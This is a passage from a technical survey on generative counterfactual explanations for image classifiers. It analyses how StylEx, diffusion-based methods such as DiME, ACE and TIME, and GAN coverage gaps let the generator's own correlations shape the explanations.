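Column $j_i$ is the change in the image that coordinate $i$ produces, and $j_i\cdot\nabla f$ is the resulting change in the score. A gradient search adds these image changes into one edit, each weighted by its effect on the score. AttFind measures each effect separately, with larger steps, and shows the image changes with the largest effects one at a time.

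Changing one coordinate while keeping the others fixed is an improvement because the difference between the two generated images, and the resulting change in the classifier's score, comes from that coordinate alone. Lang and colleagues note that the average in step 2 can be viewed as an estimate of an average causal effect. But this is the effect of changing the coordinate, and the name a viewer gives to the visible change may describe only part of it.

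Suppose in the table above coordinate A adds glasses and also ages the skin, B only ages the skin, and C whitens the hair. The classifier uses skin and hair and ignores glasses. AttFind lists A and C, and a viewer, who notices the glasses more readily than a few extra wrinkles, concludes that the classifier takes people with glasses to be old. Now suppose another classifier uses glasses and hair and ignores skin. With the same generator, A could have the same effects on the scores as before, while B had none. AttFind would then produce the same list, images and score changes for both classifiers, because it leaves out B's column, the only one that differs.

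The program has already calculated that column, so an auditor could ask for the effects of all coordinates that visibly change the skin or the glasses. This works only if the generator has a coordinate that changes one without the other. If it always draws glasses with older skin, the auditor can't use the table to tell the two classifiers apart.

Lang and Mosseri write that changing one attribute in StylEx "does not affect others". That is true of the style coordinates, which the program can set independently, but not necessarily of visible attributes such as glasses and wrinkles. Their user study would probably not have revealed a second change, because it asked viewers to describe only the most prominent one, according to the supplement to *Explaining in Style*.

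Training with the classifier's output can also create such combinations, just as training with labels can teach a generator to draw stamps with smiles. For example, a classifier might judge age only by white hair, while in the training photographs 80% of the people with white hair wear glasses and 20% of the others do. The code $w$ is much shorter than the image, so an input of "95% old" helps the generator predict glasses, and training may strengthen the weights in $A_c$ that connect the classifier's output to glasses. The classifier term does not discourage this, because the classifier does not respond to glasses.

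AttFind partly protects against this because it will not select a coordinate that adds only glasses, which leaves the classifier's score unchanged. But it can still select a coordinate that adds white hair and glasses together, and no term in the loss directly rewards the generator for separating the two.

Lang and colleagues warn that the images explain the classifier, not reality, and that an attribute may reflect a bias the classifier picked up in training. An auditor who follows this advice will assume an unexpected attribute came from the classifier or its training data, when it may just as well have come from the generator.

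### Attempts to reproduce StylEx

Lang and colleagues released a notebook with AttFind and one set of trained models, for the perceived-age classifier. They could not release the training code because it depended on internal Google software. Two groups of students and researchers in the Netherlands rebuilt the system in 2022.

In *[Re] Explaining in Style* (2022), van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues rebuilt the networks in another programming framework, loaded the released weights and ran AttFind on 250 portraits. They found the same four leading attributes for perceived age as Lang and colleagues, but the released classifier gave one of the published portraits a probability of 39%, where Lang and colleagues had printed 17%. The agreement on attributes confirms that AttFind works as described. Because the replication used the generator's original weights, it does not test whether the training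 procedure would produce such coordinates again.

They repeated the user studies with 30 people in each. Viewers who had to match edits made with the same coordinate were right 94% of the time for perceived gender (96% in the original) and 97.8% for perceived age (98.3%). The age images came from Lang and colleagues' own supplement, so that part did not test a new generator. In the other study, viewers named the change they saw. For eight of the ten coordinates, at least 70% used the same word. The most common word came from 30% of viewers for a coordinate that changed the teeth and 37% for one that changed skin colour. Viewers evidently find skin changes hard to name, although Lang and colleagues had listed a skin coordinate as the most influential for perceived age.

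Training from scratch was much harder. Lang and colleagues had needed about a week on eight graphics processors for each model. van de Geijn and colleagues had the resources to train only on handwritten eights and nines at 32 by 32 pixels, for 50,000 steps instead of 250,000. The reconstruction error often got stuck, and only one of the two training schedules that Lang and colleagues had tried converged. The converged model shown in their paper reconstructs digits, but its classifier had labelled every image an 8, so in effect the generator had trained without a classifier. Good reconstructions therefore don't show that a StylEx generator has learned anything about the classifier.

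van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, got further by writing the missing training code. They trained models on three datasets, including faces and plant leaves, at 64 by 64 pixels instead of the original 256 by 256. Their flip rates came within 1% of the published ones with the released model, but were significantly lower with their own models. They consider the results not directly comparable because of the lower resolution and poorer image quality. That is reasonable, but it leaves the original flip rates unconfirmed for any newly trained generator. A user study with 54 people supported the claim that viewers can identify the attributes "to a certain degree".

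The Fréchet Inception Distance, which is larger when a set of generated images differs more from a set of real ones, rose with the number of attributes StylEx changed. Subset selection and the ten-attribute flip rate both rely on combining changes, so the flips that need the most attributes probably come from the least realistic images.

Neither group repeated the most important test of StylEx's design, which compares generators trained with and without the classifier on the original data. The main evidence for the design is still Lang and colleagues' own experiment, in which the generator trained without the classifier could not change the classifier's prediction for any retinal image.

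### Generators without retraining

Using an existing generator avoids training a new GAN for every classifier. It also makes explanations of different classifiers easier to compare, because the generator stays the same. If each classifier has its own StylEx generator, a difference between their explanations may come from either the classifiers or the generators.

Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, leave a pretrained StyleGAN2 unchanged and train a small network, the shift predictor, to move its codes. The shift predictor takes a code $z$ and a set of requested attributes, such as "moustache" or "not bald", and returns a new code $\hat z$. A separate attribute classifier, trained on CelebA's labels, checks whether the image generated from $\hat z$ has those attributes. The loss adds the errors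 on the requested attributes to $\gamma\lVert\hat z - z\rVert$, which keeps the new code near the old one. The shift predictor is trained only on random codes and the images the GAN generates from them.

The classifier under audit labelled faces as attractive or not. Alipour and colleagues generated 200 faces, shifted each of six attributes up and down, and recorded the classifier's decisions. For an attribute that is present ($a$) or absent ($\hat a$) and a decision that is positive ($y$) or negative ($\hat y$), they calculate two probabilities:

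$$\mathrm{NEC}=P(\hat y_{A\leftarrow \hat a}\mid a,y),\qquad \mathrm{SUF}=P(y_{A\leftarrow a}\mid \hat a,\hat y).$$

The necessity score is the share of positively classified faces with the attribute that would lose the positive label without it. The sufficiency score is the share of negatively classified faces without the attribute that would gain the positive label with it. Heavier makeup and a younger look had the highest sufficiency scores for changing "not attractive" to "attractive", and the absence of baldness and of a moustache had the highest necessity scores for staying "attractive".

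The shift predictor is trained without the classifier under audit, so every classifier audited this way gets the same edited faces, and only the scores differ. This separates the generator from the classifier better than StylEx does, but it limits the explanation to attributes chosen in advance and to faces the GAN can generate.

The scores have the same weakness as AttFind's averages. Alipour and colleagues observe that when the shift predictor changes the intended attribute, others change too. They see this as a strength because it keeps the faces realistic, but their calculation assumes that the six attributes are independent. Suppose a classifier ignores makeup and lowers its score by 2 for each unit of "male", and that adding a unit of makeup also reduces "male" by 0.5. The score then rises by 1, and the method attributes the rise to makeup. Alipour and colleagues acknowledge in their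 conclusion that the method does not effectively separate the effects of different attributes.

They checked the scores against a model whose workings they knew, a logistic regression that predicted attractiveness from the attribute network's outputs. Attributes with large negative weights (male, moustache, bald) had high necessity scores when increased, and those with large positive weights (young, heavy makeup) had the highest sufficiency scores. This is encouraging, but the test is easy. The regression used the same attribute outputs that the shift predictor had learned to control, so it could not respond to anything else in the image. And since makeup had a positive weight and male a negative one, an edit that added makeup and also made the face less male would raise the predicted attractiveness through both. The scores could therefore agree with the weights even if the edits did not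 separate the two attributes.

*Style CheXplain*, a later software repository for chest X-rays, includes a StylEx-style coordinate search and an alternative that moves the code along eigenvectors, which combine many of the code's numbers. Individual coordinates are therefore only one possible set of directions to test. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) applies StylEx to medical images and also appends the classifier's output to the code, so the problem of correlated features applies there too.

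Wehrheim and colleagues (2024) keep a pretrained GAN and train a "linking network" that translates activity in a classifier's second-to-last layer into the GAN's latent space. Raising the activity of one unit in that layer then produces a picture of what the unit might represent. Because the change is made inside the classifier, the method doesn't have to search the generator for something that changes the score. But the linking network learns which pictures go with which activity, so it can pick up correlations, as StylEx's generator can. For their face classifiers, the GAN was also trained on different photographs than the classifiers were, so anything the classifiers had learned from their own photographs could appear only in a form the GAN could draw.

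## Diffusion-based counterfactuals and where the learned prior enters

StylEx and the latent searches change a short code, and a generator redraws the image from it. Most diffusion methods instead add noise to the photograph itself and remove it under the classifier's influence. The diffusion model's prior, which is what it has learned about which images are likely, fills in whatever the noise erased. The methods differ mainly in how much they leave the prior to fill in and how they use the classifier.

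### Noise and guided denoising

Adding noise to a photograph $x$ up to step $t$ gives

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a list of independent random numbers as long as the image, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ increases. Suppose $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$, so that the photograph has weight 0.8 and the noise 0.6. A faint pattern with a contrast of 0.1 that covers $n$ pixels then has a signal-to-noise ratio of $0.8\times0.1\times\sqrt n/0.6$. For the shading of a cheek, spread over 10,000 pixels, the ratio is about 13, and the shading is still easy to detect. For a fine wrinkle of 10 pixels it is about 0.4, and the noisy image contains almost no evidence that the wrinkle was there. This is why noising and denoising keep the layout of a photograph and redraw its detail.

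To remove the noise, a network takes $x_t$ and returns an average $\mu(x_t)$ and a spread $\Sigma(x_t)$ for the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$, which the program then draws at random. Guidance shifts the average:

$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(x_t)-\Sigma(x_t)\,\nabla_{x_t}L,\;\Sigma(x_t)\big).$$

The loss $L$ is small when the classifier assigns the image to the target class and the image stays close to the original. The classifier term is usually $-\lambda\log p(y\mid\cdot)$, where $p(y\mid\cdot)$ is the classifier's probability for the target class $y$ and $\lambda$ is the guidance strength.

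The shifted step approximates a draw from the product of two probabilities, the generator's for the next image and the classifier's for the target class. The approximation is accurate only when the classifier's log-probability has low curvature. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* that this condition is hard to check once the loss has several terms.

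### Four places where the prior acts

The product carries the generator's correlations into the generated images. In the example of the smile and the photographer's stamp, suppose again that the two are correlated: 40% of the generator's training portraits have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only the smile and 10% have only the stamp. The classifier ignores stamps and gives "smiling" a probability of 0.9 for portraits with a smile and 0.1 for those without. Starting from pure noise, the unguided generator puts a stamp on half of its portraits. Multiplying by the classifier's probabilities gives the four kinds of portrait weights of 0.36, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, so 74% of the portraits drawn from the product have a stamp.

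Increasing the guidance strength raises the classifier's factor to a higher power, so nearly every portrait smiles and the share with a stamp climbs to 80%, the same as among smiling portraits in the generator's training data. The classifier's signal cannot correct this because the classifier gives the same score with or without the stamp.

Lowering the noise level can reduce the share of counterfactuals that contain a stamp. If the original portrait had no stamp and the noisy version still shows the corner well enough to favor "no stamp" by a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1, the share falls from 80% to 29%. At 100 to 1, it falls to 4%. But a noise level low enough to preserve the empty corner also tends to preserve the closed mouth, so the classifier has to overcome more evidence to produce a smile. Methods that need large edits therefore use more noise, which gives the prior more influence.

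Conditioning on text or on a class is another way in. A text-to-image model predicts the noise $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,C)$ for a prompt $C$ and can also predict it for an empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference:

$$\epsilon'=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,C)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing).$$

If the prompt names the target class and the weight $w$ is large, the generator will produce its own version of that class whether or not the classifier under audit uses the same features. Augustin and colleagues therefore chose a diffusion model without class labels, so that every class feature would have to come from the classifier.

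The last place the learned prior enters is inpainting, which keeps the original pixels outside a mask and has the diffusion model fill the inside to match its surroundings. The mask determines which of the generator's changes appear in the final image.

### Steering the denoising: DiME and DVCE

DiME, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022), was the first counterfactual method to use a diffusion model. Guidance needs the classifier's gradient at every step, when the image is noisy, so the method had to get useful gradients from an ordinary classifier trained only on clean images. When Jeanneret et al. applied a smile classifier directly to the noisy images, only 19.7% of the edits flipped its decision.

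At each step, DiME therefore fully denoises the current image, takes the gradient on the clean version, and uses it to guide one step of the noisy image. With a starting level of 60 (out of 200), one explanation takes $60+59+\dots+1=1{,}830$ runs of the diffusion network. The flip rate rose to 97.9%. If an edit fails, the program raises the guidance strength from 8 to 10 and then to 15.

The same experiment included a run without classifier guidance, in which noising and denoising alone flipped the classifier's prediction for 8.6% of the images. A few of the guided flips were therefore probably not caused by the guidance either. The model also did not reproduce pendants and hands exactly.

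Computing the correct gradient with respect to the noisy image requires backpropagating through the whole denoising chain. That takes too much memory, so DiME instead multiplies the gradient with respect to the clean image by $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. The prior therefore doesn't filter the classifier's gradient the way $JJ^{\top}$ does in latent search. It only corrects the image in the remaining denoising steps, and few remain near the end. This may partly explain why so few of DiME's flips on Bender and colleagues' squares worked on a second network.

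Augustin and colleagues' method, DVCE, uses a cheaper estimate of the clean image, computed in one step from the network's noise prediction:

$$\hat x=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The diffusion process starts halfway along a chain of 200 steps. The method scales the classifier's gradient and the gradient of the distance to the original to length one, then combines them with weights of 0.1 and 0.15. This scaling lets the same settings work for different photographs and classifiers.

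For adversarially robust classifiers this is enough. When Augustin and colleagues guided the process with an ordinary Swin transformer, a modern image classifier without adversarial training, the pictures hardly changed although the classifier's answer did. Their remedy brings in a third network, a robust classifier trained on the same classes. Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier under audit and $w$ that of the robust one. If the angle between them is at most 30°, the method uses $w$ alone. Otherwise it projects $w$ onto a cone of 30° around $v$, which after scaling to length one gives

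$$\cos 30^\circ\,\hat v+\sin 30^\circ\,\hat w_\perp\approx 0.87\,\hat v+0.5\,\hat w_\perp,$$

where $\hat v$ is the direction of $v$ and $\hat w_\perp$ the direction of the part of $w$ perpendicular to it.

A small step in this direction always raises the audited classifier's score, so the flip is genuine, but the visible changes may come from the robust model. According to *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), when the two gradients differ strongly, the counterfactual comes mainly from the robust model. This is plausible for the visible content, because the Swin transformer's gradient on its own changed almost nothing a person could see, but by length the audited classifier contributes more (0.87 against 0.5). If the audited network recognises timber wolves by their ears and the robust one by snow, for example, snow could appear in the picture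 while the invisible part of the step raises the score. Augustin and colleagues list their reliance on a robust model as a limitation, though mainly because such models are hard to train.

### Filtering an attack: ACE

ACE reverses the arrangement. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, run an ordinary adversarial attack on the image, but place the diffusion model between the image and the classifier:

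$$\arg\min_{x'}\; L_{class}\big(F_\tau(x');y'\big)+\lambda_d\,d(x',x).$$

$F_\tau$ adds noise up to step $\tau$ and then removes it, and $y'$ is the target class. Each of the 50 attack steps backpropagates the classifier's gradient through all of $F_\tau$, so the denoiser's Jacobian filters that gradient, as in SCE.

ACE's filter is shallow, using 5 of 50 steps for CelebA portraits and 5 of 100 for traffic scenes, compared with 60 of 200 for DiME and 100 of 200 for DVCE. The noise schedules differ, so these proportions are only roughly comparable, but they are consistent with how much each method's counterfactuals vary between runs. Jeanneret and colleagues generated several counterfactuals for the same photograph, changing only the random noise, and found an average perceptual distance between them of 0.110 for ACE without its inpainting stage and 0.213 for DiME. Because the photograph and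 the classifier were fixed, this variation comes from the random noise and how the generator turns it into an image. Papers on counterfactuals usually count such diversity as a virtue, but Jeanneret and colleagues note that part of DiME's comes from regions that should not change, such as the background.

Even the shallow filter has side effects. While targeting a smile it could change the hairstyle, which Jeanneret and colleagues presume has nothing to do with smiling. They therefore add a second stage. The program compares the edited image with the original, marks the regions with the largest differences as a mask $m$, and runs the denoising once more from the noisy edit. At each step it replaces everything outside the mask with an equally noisy copy of the original:

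$$x_t'=m\cdot x_t+(1-m)\cdot x_t^{\text{orig}}.$$

The final image matches the original outside the mask. On the smile classifier, the flip rate was still 99.86% with those regions restored, so changes there were seldom necessary for the flip.

The mask depends on how much a region changed, though, and the classifier plays no part in choosing it. If the generator adds a conspicuous stamp along with the smile, the stamp falls inside the mask and stays. If the classifier responds to a faint change of skin texture, the mask may exclude it, so the viewer will not see it. The flip test catches this omission only when the remaining changes are too weak to flip the decision.

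Jeanneret and colleagues also checked two findings without a generator. The counterfactuals for an age classifier often added a frown, and those for a smile classifier raised the cheekbones and reddened the cheeks. The researchers photographed a person before and after frowning, in the same setting, and the age classifier's prediction changed from young to old. The smile classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. There are only a few photographs, but because no diffusion model generated them, they are better evidence about the classifiers than any of the flip rates.

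### TIME: learning from the classifier's labels

DiME, DVCE and ACE all need the classifier's gradient, which an auditor may not have. TIME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), needs only the classifier's predicted labels. It uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on a very large collection of captioned pictures from the web. TIME leaves Stable Diffusion's weights unchanged and teaches it new "words" through textual inversion. The image generator receives each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Textual inversion starts with an unused word and adjusts its embedding until prompts that contain it help the generator remove noise from a chosen set of images.

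The procedure has three stages.

1. Learn a context word from all the training images, without labels. It captures what the dataset looks like in general, for example centred portraits of celebrities.
2. Sort the images by the classifier's prediction. For each class $i$, learn a class word from the images that the classifier put in that class, by minimising the noise-prediction error $\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C_i)\rVert^2$, where the prompt $C_i$ contains both the context word and the class word.
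3. To explain one image, add noise to it by an exactly reversible procedure under the prompt for its present class, then remove the noise under the prompt for the target class.

In the third stage TIME replaces the empty prompt of classifier-free guidance with the opposing class. For a target class $i$ and a present class $j$, the noise prediction is

$$(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C_i)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C_j).$$

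If the edited image does not flip the classifier, the program tries again with more noise or stronger guidance.

TIME therefore uses the classifier only to sort the training images and to check whether an edit flips the prediction. Suppose one smile classifier relies on the mouth and another on the cheekbones, but the two agree on every training image. TIME then gets the same sorted sets, learns the same words and, for any photograph, tries the same edits in the same order. The explanations can differ only in which attempt first flips the classifier. Real classifiers disagree on some images, but two that are each 95% accurate on a two-class training set agree on at least 90% of it. The learned words therefore mostly reflect how the classes differ in the data.

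A short calculation shows what the guidance draws. A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to minus the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image. The difference between the two predictions therefore points along

$$\nabla\log p(x_t\mid i)-\nabla\log p(x_t\mid j)=\nabla\log\frac{P(i\mid x_t)}{P(j\mid x_t)},$$

by Bayes' rule. $P(i\mid x_t)$ is the probability that the clean image behind $x_t$ is one the classifier would label $i$. If the generator had learned both sets perfectly and there were no noise, this ratio would depend only on the classifier's decision. With noise, anything that gives a clue to the decision counts. Suppose 60% of the faces that the classifier calls smiling have long hair, against 20% of the others, and the classifier looks only at the corners of the mouth. At a moderate noise level the corners have vanished, because they cover few pixels, but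 the outline of the hair remains. Long hair then triples the odds of "smiling", and the guidance lengthens the hair.

TIME works at such noise levels, adding noise up to step 25, 30 or 35 of 50. In a test on 1,000 portraits, going from 25 steps with weak guidance to 35 steps with stronger guidance raised the flip rate from 30.1% to 95.0% but lowered the similarity between the original and edited faces from 0.90 to 0.63. Jeanneret and colleagues recommend using as little noise and guidance as possible and raising the guidance first if the edit fails. The toy portraits above support this advice, since extra guidance cannot push the stamp beyond its share among smiling faces, whereas extra noise removes the evidence that the original had no stamp.

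Leaving out TIME's context word reduced its flip rate from 92.9% to 73.9%. That word contains no information from the classifier, so a substantial part of TIME's success rate depends on how well the generator imitates the dataset.

On high-quality CelebA portraits, TIME flipped 97.1% of smile decisions and 89.9% of age decisions. A face-recognition network recognised the same person in 96.6% of the smile edits but only 79.3% of the age edits, compared with 99.6% of ACE's age edits. On traffic scenes, where the classifier decides whether a car should stop or move on, TIME flipped 81.8% of decisions and usually altered the whole scene. Jeanneret and colleagues see useful hints in these pictures, such as red lights that disappear when the decision changes to "move". The classifier probably does use red lights, but they would also disappear if TIME had learned from the true labels with no classifier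 involved.

The TIME paper objects to some other text-to-image methods because they look for biases in datasets and not for what a classifier has learned. The objection also applies to TIME, but less strongly, because TIME sorts the images by the classifier's own predictions, including its mistakes. TIME's advantages are practical, since it trains a few embeddings in hours, while earlier methods trained a generator for days, and one explanation took 45 seconds, compared with 163 for DiME.

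### Directions in a compressed code

Querying a classifier on edited images reveals more about it than sorting existing images. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) does this with a diffusion autoencoder, which splits an image into a short semantic code, typically 512 numbers, and a noise map the size of the image that holds small details such as the position of individual strands of hair.

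Sobieski and Biecek take one photograph, make many small random changes to its latent code, and generate an image from each changed code. They record the classifier's score for each image and its visual distance from the original, then train a small proxy network to predict both from the code. The network's gradient gives a direction in the code that lowers the score without changing the picture too much. Its second derivatives give further directions, perpendicular to one another, along which score and distance vary most. A direction found from a single face flipped the classifier's decision on other images throughout the dataset. On CelebA portraits, Sobieski and Biecek report better results than the leading earlier method that works without access to the classifier's gradients.

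Two classifiers that agree on all the training images could get different directions here, because the method measures how each classifier responds to changes. The directions still belong to the generator's code, and a direction may change two features together, as one of AttFind's coordinates may. When such a direction works on many faces, the link between the features is consistent, but it may well come from the generator.

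Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, take the code from a model that has nothing to do with the classifier. Their method, DiDAE, encodes the image with CLIP, a general network trained to match pictures with captions, and trains a diffusion model to redraw images from CLIP's codes. It breaks the code into perpendicular components, either by lining them up with labelled attributes or by taking the directions of greatest variation. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the code's numbers, learns to imitate the classifier. For a code $z$, probe weights $w$ and component $v_k$, the edit is

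$$\delta=-\frac{2\,w^{\top}z}{w^{\top}v_k}\,v_k,$$

which reverses the sign of the probe's score exactly, since $w^{\top}(z+\delta)=-w^{\top}z$.

The formula yields an edit for every component with nonzero weight, even one the probe barely relies on. If the score is 1.2 and the component for hair colour has weight 0.6, the step is 4 units long. For earrings, with weight 0.03, the step is 80 units long, and the decoder has to generate an image from a code far from that of any real photograph. Readers therefore need the step lengths to interpret the images. The flip is exact only for the probe, which uses only what CLIP encodes.

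DiDAE's main advantage is its speed of about 64 images per second, while SCE takes 50 seconds per image. On the squares dataset, 17.5% of DiDAE's edits flipped both the classifier and a network trained to imitate it, compared with 36.0% for SCE and 6.0% for DiME. That test favoured DiDAE, because Bender and Morik replaced CLIP with an encoder trained to output the four quantities that define each picture (the square's two coordinates and the two brightness levels), whereas no such list exists for photographs.

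### General-purpose generators

CLIP and Stable Diffusion were trained on far broader data than the classifiers they help to explain. A broad generator removes the need to train one for each dataset. It may also be able to draw combinations that the classifier's training set lacks, such as the small circles missing from Dombrowski and colleagues' hypothetical dataset.

*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) uses SCE's smoothed gradient with Stable Diffusion 3 for portraits and PathLDM for microscope images of tissue, without retraining either model. It searches over the compressed image, using a surrogate classifier as SCE does and masks that limit where each edit can fall. It works at up to 1024 by 1024 pixels.

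| Test | Measure | SCE | SCE-LITE-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | Flips that also fool a smoothed copy | 100% | 86.7% |
| Blond hair, correlated with gender | Flips that also fool a smoothed copy | 98.9% | 100% |
| Tissue, correlated with hospital | Flips that also fool a smoothed copy | 95.3% | 75.8% |
| Tissue, correlated with hospital | Share of classifier's error removed by retraining | 22.2% | 47.9% |

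Zeid and Bender write that their method had the highest fidelity on the datasets with planted correlations. Their figures support this for the portraits but not for the tissue. They credit the improvement in retraining to a generator with broader training. This is possible, but the two methods also differ in their search and their masks. When they kept Stable Diffusion 3 and replaced the surrogate's gradient with the classifier's own, the first figure in the table for SCE-LITE-HQ fell from 86.7% to 44.4%. The source of the gradient thus matters a great deal, although the measure favors the surrogate because it checks each flip against a smoothed network that they trained in much the same way.

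Their most striking example is also the most ambiguous. When the method made portraits blond at high resolution, it also changed the eye colour. Zeid and Bender conclude that it had identified blue eyes as a confounding feature, which FastDiME, a faster successor to DiME, had missed because it worked at a lower resolution. The classifier may have learned to use eye colour, since blond hair and blue eyes go together in the portraits. But they probably also go together in Stable Diffusion 3's training images, and a generator that links them would add blue eyes even if the classifier used only hair. Changing only the eyes and measuring the classifier's score would show whether it uses eye colour.

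*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) uses the generator only to carry out edits specified in text. The method represents each image as a set of objects and searches for the target-class image whose objects differ least, measured by distance in WordNet, a database of word meanings. These differences give a list of objects to add, remove or replace. A vision-language model may choose the order of the edits. Other networks find and outline each object, and a Stable Diffusion inpainting model redraws that region from a text prompt. The classifier labels the image after each edit, and the process stops when the label changes.

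This works with any system that returns a label. Spanos and colleagues also applied it to several versions of Claude, a commercial vision-language model, asking each question seven times and taking the majority answer. They do not train the inpainting model on the dataset, because training would transfer the dataset's correlations to the pictures. The general model still has biases, but they are the same for every classifier, as with Alipour and colleagues' GAN.

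They use the success rate to test whether a classifier reasons in human concepts. On traffic scenes, two convolutional networks changed their predictions in 84.8% and 88.9% of cases, and the images deteriorated with more edits. They conclude that these networks do not reason as people do. But an edit can also fail because the inpainting model drew an unconvincing pedestrian, and after several edits the classifier may be responding to the accumulated damage. Spanos and colleagues similarly criticize methods that leave more to the diffusion model. Stable Diffusion might add a blob that looks like a bus, and a viewer would conclude that buses matter to the classifier, when it may have reacted only to the altered pixels. Their own method at least records what the generator was supposed to draw, which makes such a mistake easier to notice.

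| Method | What the classifier supplies | What the generator supplies |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | Gradient on a clean version of the image at each denoising step | Everything lost after 60 of 200 noise steps, redrawn by a model trained on the same dataset |
| DVCE | Gradient at each step, combined with a robust classifier's gradient if the classifier is not robust | Everything lost after half the noise steps, redrawn by a model trained without class labels |
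| ACE | Gradient passed back through noising and denoising | Removal of implausible patterns, and the final drawing inside the mask |
| TIME | Labels that sort the training images, and a check of the finished edit | The appearance of each class, learned from the sorted images, and most of the redrawn detail |
| Global Counterfactual Directions | Scores for many edited copies of one image | The short code, and the features that change together along each direction |
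| DiDAE | Outputs for a linear probe to imitate | CLIP's features, their division into components, and a decoder trained on the dataset |
| SCE-LITE-HQ | Outputs for a smooth surrogate to imitate, which then supplies the gradient | Everything redrawn inside the mask, with the correlations of a general model |
| V-CECE | A label after each edit | The appearance of every object added or replaced, and of whatever fills the gap when one is removed |

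## Features the generator cannot draw

A coverage gap is a feature that real images contain but the generator rarely or never draws. If the classifier relies on that feature, the search either flips the decision by changing something else, as when it produced a very wide grin instead of the photographer's stamp, or fails. An auditor cannot recognise the gap from either outcome, because the grin looks like any other successful explanation and searches also fail for other reasons.

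A high flip rate does not show that the generator can draw every feature the classifier uses. A generator that can draw three of four such features may still flip the classifier's prediction on every image, and the fourth feature will not appear in any explanation.

### StylEx without its classifier

An experiment in *Explaining in Style* shows how large the effect of a gap can be. Lang and colleagues removed both components that bring the classifier into StylEx's training, leaving a standard StyleGAN2, and ran AttFind on it. They also searched a standard StyleGAN2 with the older method of Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, which selects the style coordinates whose values differ most between labelled groups of images. For six classifiers, they ran their flip-rate test on both of these versions and on the full StylEx, using 1,000 images and changing up to ten attributes.

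| Classifier | Generator trained with the classifier, AttFind | Standard generator, AttFind | Standard generator, older search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |

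On retinal photographs, the flip rate rose from 0% to 100% when Lang and colleagues included the classifier in the generator's training. They found that the standard generator's images had collapsed into one class, "healthy". They attribute the large differences for retinas and leaves to subtle features confined to small areas, which a GAN is likely to miss if its training does not involve the classifier.

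The better generator made almost no difference for the two face classifiers. Any convincing portrait generator has to draw hair, skin and glasses, so the standard one could already change their decisions, though it may still have missed something they use. The leaves are more worrying because the standard generator flipped the classifier's decision on 58.2% of them. An auditor with only that generator would have had hundreds of successful explanations and no sign that a better generator would have shown more.

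On perceived age, the two searches both used a standard generator, but one flipped 16.9% of the images and the other 93.0%, so a low flip rate can come from the search alone. Even the two flip rates of zero for retinas would not have proved that the generator was at fault if Lang and colleagues had not also examined its images. They removed both classifier components together, so the experiment doesn't show which component closes the gap.

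### What GANs leave out

Researchers call the tendency of a GAN to ignore part of its training data mode dropping. Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, discuss a partial explanation based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. Let $p$ be the distribution of real images and $q$ the generator's. Suppose 2% of real retinas have a certain lesion and the generator draws only retinas without it, but otherwise perfectly. Then

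$$D_{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)=\log\frac{1}{0.98}\approx 0.02,\qquad D_{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\infty.$$

Maximum-likelihood training minimises the divergence on the right, so the model cannot leave the lesion out. Under ideal conditions, a common form of GAN training minimises the divergence on the left, minus a bounded quantity. Leaving the lesion out raises this objective very little, whereas drawing a lesion that could not occur in a real photograph would make the left-hand divergence infinite. A GAN that has difficulty drawing a feature therefore reaches a lower loss by omitting it.

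Li and Malik warn that this result assumes an infinitely powerful discriminator and access to the true distribution of images. Real training uses a finite set of photographs, for which the left-hand divergence is undefined. They also cite a proof that discriminators of realistic size cannot, in general, detect dropped modes. People are not much better at detecting them, because nobody can remember enough training images to notice what a set of generated images lacks.

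Bau, Zhu and colleagues' *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) appears to be the first direct study of these omissions. They ran 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images through a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, and compared the average area of each class. A GAN trained on photographs of churches drew too few pixels of people, cars and fences. For bedrooms, they combined the differences into a single distance, which was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, compared with 5.57 between two random samples of real bedrooms. StyleGAN, the closest of the three, still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

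These areas don't show whether a GAN omitted an object or drew it badly, because a segmentation network may not recognise a badly drawn person. Bau and colleagues therefore had the GANs redraw real photographs that contained the missing objects. But with a 15-layer generator, the usual searches for a latent code failed even on images that the GAN had generated itself, for which an exact code exists. A person might then be missing from a reconstruction because the search failed.

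Their solution was to discard the early layers and search only for an input to the remaining ones, $G_f$. Every image that the whole generator can draw is also one that its later layers can draw:

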